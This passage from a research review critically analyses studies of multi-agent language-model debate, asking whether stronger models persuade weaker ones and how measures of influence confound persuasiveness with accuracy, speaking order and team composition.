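A second model is meant to identify which changes of mind matter. Wu and colleagues sorted each agent's moves into 12 transitions, according to whether the agent started in a majority, in a minority or with no majority present, and whether it was right before and after. They then related the counts to final accuracy using ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero to handle overlapping predictors. Moves from a wrong majority to the correct answer had the largest positive coefficient, and Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that successful debate depends on overturning wrong consensus.

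Much of that link is true by definition. Suppose two of three agents share a wrong answer and the third is right. If one of the two switches to the correct answer, the vote changes from wrong to right. An agent that stays with a unanimous correct team changes nothing. A move out of a wrong majority would therefore get a large weight even if agents switched at random. The weights show which moves help a majority vote most, but not what caused a move or which agent caused it.

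### Predicting adoption is easier than predicting harm

Hao and colleagues used logistic regression for prediction. Its nine features were all available before the agents read one another's responses and without the answer key. Three described the receiver's confidence, based on the probability it assigned to its answer, and one was the length of its reasoning. The other five described how the answers were spread across the group, such as the size of the largest opposing bloc. They tested the regression on questions not used to fit it, so no question had agents in both the training and test data.

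The model predicted well which receivers would adopt a peer's answer. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a case with the event above one without it, was 0.804. For harmful adoption, the AUC was 0.661, with an interval from 0.629 to 0.692. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since 41% of receivers adopted a peer's answer and 9.6% did so harmfully. The gap arises because being outnumbered makes an agent likely to switch whether it is right or wrong, but a switch is harmful only if the agent was right, and none of the nine features directly measures that.

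Hu (2026) argues more generally in *One Axis, No Brake* that any filter for harmful answer changes is in effect a detector of correct first answers, because among agents that changed their answer, the change was harmful exactly when the first answer was correct. Across six model families, the best signals from the models themselves, including their internal activations, detected correct first answers with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.89. A classifier that read the model's own explanation for the change had an AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing.

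The logic holds for any debate, but the measured ceiling may not hold when agents exchange arguments. Receivers in Hu's experiments saw only how many peers chose each answer, whereas an argument that a receiver can check is extra evidence about who is right.

Hao and colleagues took the 20% of receivers they predicted were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told them to change their own answer only if they could name a concrete reason it was wrong. In that group, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points, but corrective adoption fell by 2.1 and moves between wrong answers by 5.5. The instruction made agents less likely to change their answers in general and did not improve accuracy, which changed by −0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.0.

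An earlier test of the same instruction used the answer key to select only agents that had started out right. Accuracy in the highest-risk group rose from 42.5% to 57.1%, but anything that discourages such agents from changing their answers will raise accuracy, even an order never to change them.

An influence regression avoids this obstacle because the analyst runs it after the debate, with the answer key, and can include $C_s$ and $C_r$ as known values. It also has a different purpose from a predictor. The predictor's nine features contain nothing about who sent the message, and the agents were all copies of GPT-4o, so the AUC of 0.804 doesn't show whether, or how much, senders differ in persuasiveness.

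## What studies find about stronger and weaker models

Studies that compare stronger and weaker models disagree about whether strength makes a model more persuasive. Much of the disagreement arises because most of these studies measure influence by whose answer spread, without checking whether that answer was right.

### Large and small models in pairs

Laustsen and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on three binary tasks: detecting sarcasm, judging sentiment and answering yes/no commonsense questions. They paired the largest models from four families with each other, and large models with small ones from the same family.

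Each model labelled every item ten times alone, then ten more times after reading its own earlier response next to a peer's opposite label and explanation. The influence score is the rise in the probability that the model gives the peer's label. For example, if a model calls a sentence sarcastic in 3 of 10 solo runs and in 8 of 10 runs after a peer argues for sarcasm, the influence score is 0.5.

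Most scores were above 0.5, and susceptibility varied about twice as much as persuasiveness. As a receiver, Gemma-27B scored between 0.78 and 0.89, depending on the task, while GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.28 on sarcasm.

A receiver's score also depends on what else is in its prompt. On sarcasm, Qwen-72B barely moved towards Llama-70B's label (0.13) when it could see its own earlier response, but its score rose to 0.76 when it couldn't. Llama-70B's score as a receiver was 0.53 in both cases, so which model is more susceptible depends on whether agents can see their own earlier responses.

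#### What the label adjustment does

Models often lean towards one label. On sarcasm, there were at least 7,000 items on which GPT-OSS-20B always gave one label and Gemma-27B always gave the other, but only 18 items with the labels reversed. If Laustsen and colleagues had averaged over items, the more common combination of labels would have determined the score.

They instead sorted disagreements into seven cases, according to whether each model always gave the first label, always gave the second, or varied. They calculated a score for each case and averaged the seven scores with equal weight, so the case with 18 items counts as much as the one with 7,000.

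This balances the labels but doesn't control for correctness. A strong sender that is right in most of its disagreements, whichever label it gives, will still outscore an equally persuasive weak sender if receivers accept correct answers more readily.

Laustsen and colleagues report accuracy separately. Small receivers gained more from large peers than large receivers did from small peers, as one would expect if the large models' labels were right more often.

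#### Does the size advantage disappear?

Larger models had higher scores as senders when averaged over all same-family pairs. Laustsen and colleagues found that this came mostly from large models reading copies of themselves, and that the systematic advantage disappeared in mixed pairs.

The larger model's advantage varies by family when the published scores are averaged for each case. On sarcasm, Gemma-27B scored 0.90 when sending to Gemma-4B, and Gemma-4B scored 0.81 when sending to Gemma-27B. On sentiment, Gemma-4B scored higher, with 0.81 to Gemma-27B's 0.77. Qwen-72B scored well above Qwen-7B on both tasks, with 0.49 to 0.16 on sarcasm and 0.55 to 0.30 on sentiment.

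But comparing the two directions of a mixed pair can't separate persuasiveness from susceptibility, because the receiver changes along with the sender.

One of the seven cases allows a better comparison. When both models sometimes give each label, the researchers tested both directions equally often. One of the two labels is correct, so the sender defends the correct answer in exactly half of these tests, however accurate it is. The scores for this case, with the receiver held fixed, are:

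| Receiver | Sarcasm, large sender | Sarcasm, small sender | Sentiment, large sender | Sentiment, small sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-27B | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The large sender has the higher score in seven of the eight comparisons. One sender in each row is a copy of the receiver, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because the large sender also leads in all four comparisons where the small sender is the copy. Llama showed no such advantage for the large sender. Llama-8B, as a receiver, moved about equally towards both senders on sarcasm (0.25 for the large, 0.26 for the small) and more towards the small one on sentiment (0.20 for the large, 0.29 for the small).

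So size may still help in some model families when accuracy can't, but the evidence is thin. The mixed Gemma and Qwen pairs had only 110 to 310 items of this kind per task, the items differ between senders, and both models were unsure on all of them.

Some senders may be more persuasive partly because they write longer explanations. GPT-OSS-20B, by far the most persuasive model on sarcasm, averaged 23 words per explanation, compared with 7 for Llama-70B, which often stated its label without giving a reason.

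### Strong and weak models taking turns

Xu and colleagues formed ten teams from seven models. Each team had one strong agent and two copies of a weaker model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. The teams debated 798 questions from four multiple-choice tests.

Influence here is the share of disagreements between standalone answers that end on the strong model's answer, measured on about 45% of the questions.

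The level of this measure mixes accuracy with persuasion. The strong models averaged 62.32% alone and the weak ones 41.29%. Imagine a group that always settles on the correct answer when either side has it, and picks between the two sides at random when both are wrong. Such a group doesn't favour either model, but the strong model's influence would be

$$50\% + \frac{62.32 - 41.29}{2 \times 45} \approx 73\%$$

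The measured score was 79.84% with the strong agent first and 58.83% with it last. Because an even-handed group could score 73%, neither result shows whether the strong models were more persuasive than the weak ones when both were equally correct.

The measure also treats the two sides differently. The weak side has two of the three votes, so it can win a disagreement without persuading anyone, while the strong agent has to persuade at least one of the weak agents.

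#### Why the comparison between orders still works

Comparing speaking orders avoids most of these problems. The models, questions and standalone answers are the same in both orders, so the strong model is right equally often in both. The 21-point difference in influence must come from the order, or from what the agents said because of it.

Speaking order almost completely reversed which side won in one team, where Gemini 2.5 Flash debated two copies of its Lite version on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Flash's influence was 80% when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last. An analyst who saw only one order would reach a different conclusion about which model was dominant depending on which order it was.

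The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Across all teams, accuracy was 68.78% with the strong agent first and 66.43% with it last. The 21-point shift applied to 45% of the questions, so about 9.5 more debates per 100 questions ended on the strong model's answer.

If those 9.5 were typical disagreements, accuracy should have risen by about 4.4 points, because the strong model gives 21 more correct answers than the weak model for every 45 disagreements. It rose by only 2.34 points. Speaking first therefore seems to have helped spread the strong model's wrong answers as well as its correct ones, although the order could also have affected accuracy on the other 55% of questions.

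#### Influence and the gap in ability

Xu and colleagues also found that the strong agent's influence grew with its lead in standalone accuracy. Each extra point of lead was associated with 0.90 points more influence when the strong agent spoke last, and about 0.52 points more when it spoke first.

Such a slope can appear even if strong models are no better at persuading. In the even-handed group, each extra point of accuracy adds about 1.1 points of influence if the share of disagreements stays the same. Both measured slopes are lower.

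Changing the agents' instructions shows another way influence differs from persuasion. The researchers told the strong agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence. When it spoke last, its influence rose from 58.83% to 68.38%, and accuracy rose by 1.64 points. Part of the gain in influence may come from the agent keeping its own answer, which reflects lower susceptibility rather than greater persuasiveness.

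When the weak agents were also made more accommodating, the strong agent's influence rose further, to 71.43%, but accuracy fell from 68.08% to 67.23%, presumably because the weak agents gave up some correct answers.

### Qwen3 against DeepSeek-R1

Vamosi concludes from debates on 10,112 yes/no questions that Qwen3 both reasons and persuades better than DeepSeek-R1. Both models had 32 billion parameters. A randomly chosen model answered first, and the other read its answer and either agreed or objected. If it objected, the debate continued for up to four rounds.

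Both models improved, Qwen3 to 89.41% and DeepSeek-R1 to 87.45%. This 1.96-point gap is too large for both scores to cover the same questions, because the models failed to agree in only 148 debates (1.5%). Each score presumably covers the questions that model answered first, which would mean it gave its starting answers without seeing the other model's.

These accuracies give the net gain, meaning corrections minus losses, but not the two rates behind it. Dividing the net gain by the share of answers that started out wrong partly adjusts for DeepSeek-R1 having more errors to correct:

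| Type of question | Qwen3, before and after | Net gain per initial error | DeepSeek-R1, before and after | Net gain per initial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 93.77%, 96.24% | 40% | 90.67%, 94.62% | 42% |
| Intervention | 89.80%, 93.51% | 36% | 77.29%, 89.06% | 52% |
| Counterfactual | 71.53%, 80.35% | 31% | 67.94%, 80.04% | 38% |
| All | 84.16%, 89.41% | 33% | 78.03%, 87.45% | 43% |

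DeepSeek-R1 gained more per error than Qwen3 on every type of question. The gap was tiny on association questions, where the two models' starting accuracies were closest, and largest on intervention questions, where Qwen3 started 12.5 points ahead. This pattern would be expected if the gap came from having a more accurate partner. In the invented debate at the start, both models follow the same rule, yet the weak model gains 44% per initial error and the strong one loses 10%.

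The better evidence is Vamosi's breakdown of the disputed questions by whether the first speaker started out right and whether the final answer was right. Because each question has only two possible answers, knowing whether the first speaker started out right also tells us whether the other side did. Vamosi concludes from this breakdown that Qwen3 did "a much better job of defending its correct answers".

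If that holds as a share of the disputes in which each model started out right, accuracy alone can't explain it. But with only two models, we can't tell whether Qwen3 was more persuasive or DeepSeek-R1 more susceptible. The questions that only Qwen3 got right may also differ in difficulty from those that only DeepSeek-R1 got right. And the second speaker had already read the first one's answer when it objected, so cases where it gave way immediately aren't counted as disputes.

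DeepSeek-R1's short replies complicate the comparison further. Of its 6,247 debate replies, 1,412 had 100 characters or fewer, compared with 11 of Qwen3's 5,986. The models' private reasoning was similar in length, so DeepSeek-R1 apparently worked through the problem but left its reasoning out of these replies. A different prompt might remove much of the gap.

### Teams that know who the expert is

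If strong models reliably persuaded their teammates, a team with one expert should do about as well as the expert alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four agents that discussed a problem freely for four rounds and then voted.

Some of their tasks come from research on human teams. In one, the agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent, the expert, notes explaining how useful each item is. They scored each ranking by its distance from NASA's, so lower scores are better. Some teams were four copies of one model, so the expert differed from its teammates only in what it knew. This separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of using a different model.

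The expert alone had an error of 14.8, but the team's error was 25.4, even after the researchers told the other agents who the expert was and asked them to start from its ranking. Teams that didn't know who the expert was did about as well, at 25.1. When all four agents had the notes, the error was 16.2, so discussion alone doesn't explain the team's higher error.

Pappu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to compromise. In the transcripts, teams fell further short of their expert when non-experts proposed middle positions (a correlation of 0.55 with the shortfall) and when the expert accommodated the others (0.58). The expert's tendency to give way may therefore matter as much as its failure to persuade. This result might not carry over to multiple-choice debates, because agents can compromise between two rankings but not between options B and C.

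#### Results on ordinary benchmarks

The researchers also formed teams of four different models and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. For these teams, the expert on each question was a model that had answered it correctly, or the most accurate model overall if none had.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | At least one model right |
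|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Teams that were not told who their expert was fell up to 41.1% short of the last column, which represents a team that always uses a correct member's answer. Teams that were told fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of it. The paper's headline instead presents 41.1% as the maximum shortfall from the expert, even when teams are told who it is.

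Teams that were not told which member was the expert scored within two points of the best single model (at most two questions out of 100) on four of the five benchmarks, and fell far short only on MATH-500. Teams that were told beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but they had an advantage because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert.

Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, suggest that a strong model can raise a weak team's accuracy through discussion. GPT-5 scored 29% alone, and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. A vote on their separate answers was right 14% of the time, but after discussion the team was right 28% of the time, even though no model was identified as the expert. The extra correct answers probably came mostly from GPT-5. On MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini scored at least 14 points higher than its teammates,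 but discussion raised the team's score only from 61% to 63%.

Neither result measures persuasiveness at equal correctness. The score rises when GPT-5's correct answers spread but doesn't change when its wrong answers replace other wrong answers. Pappu and colleagues also don't report which agent's answer each receiver adopted.

### Do a strong model's teammates correct themselves less?

Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the quality of each agent's arguments in their logic puzzles. In eight-player puzzles, teammates ended up right 80% of the time when GPT-5-mini gave a high-quality argument, compared with 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1-mini gave one. Wu and colleagues call this a strong model paradox.

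Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't judge good arguments well. A simpler explanation is that the two senders, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, had different teammates. The analysis covers two of their teams. Both senders played with Qwen-flash, but GPT-5-mini's other teammate was Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, while GPT-4.1-mini's was Gemini-2.5-flash.

Gemini-2.5-flash-lite left a wrong majority much less often than Gemini-2.5-flash in the same study (3.6% against 34.4%, though the two figures come from different teams). If Qwen-flash ended up right 93% of the time in both teams, and each teammate contributed half of the cases, then Gemini-2.5-flash-lite being right 67% of the time would bring the average down to 80%, regardless of GPT-5-mini's answers.

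The arguments may also concern different problems. A weaker model probably gives good arguments mostly about easy players, whose roles its teammates can work out anyway, while a stronger model can also give good arguments about hard players. The 80% and 93% figures don't adjust for this, or for how many teammates were right before they read the argument, so the result is very weak evidence that strong models make their teammates less likely to correct themselves.

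### The two most telling cells

Comparing disagreements where only the strong model is right with those where only the weak model is right would settle most of these questions. If the weak model adopts the strong model's wrong answers more often than the strong model adopts the weak model's, the strong model's errors spread more easily. The same disagreements also show how readily each model accepts a correction.

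| Study | Strong wrong, weak right | Strong right, weak wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Laustsen and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | Not reported | One example debate |
| Vamosi | Charted for disputed questions | Charted for disputed questions |
| Pappu and colleagues | Only within team accuracy | Only within team accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | Sorted by majority, not by opponent | Sorted by majority, not by opponent |

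Vamosi comes closest, but tested only one pair of models, and the second speaker never answered without first seeing the other model's answer. The mixed teams in Wynn and colleagues' study must also include many cases of both kinds, but the flip counts aren't broken down by sender.

There is indirect evidence that teams don't always adopt a strong model's errors. In the debates of Xu and colleagues, teams were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the strong models alone when the strong agent spoke last, and 6.5 points more accurate when it spoke first. The teams must therefore have correctly answered some questions that the strong model got wrong alone. Some of those answers may have come from the weak model, and others may have emerged during the debate.

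The example debate in Xu and colleagues' paper shows the opposite danger. When answering alone, the strong model correctly said that engineers choose the dimensions of a machine key by the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, it spoke after two weak agents had both named the thickness of the key, and it immediately adopted their answer. When the researchers told it to be less agreeable, it kept the correct answer, and both weak agents switched to that answer in the next round.

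One example can't show how common either outcome is. Xu and colleagues could fill in both cells for all ten teams without running another debate, because they recorded every model's standalone answer and their benchmarks come with answer keys.
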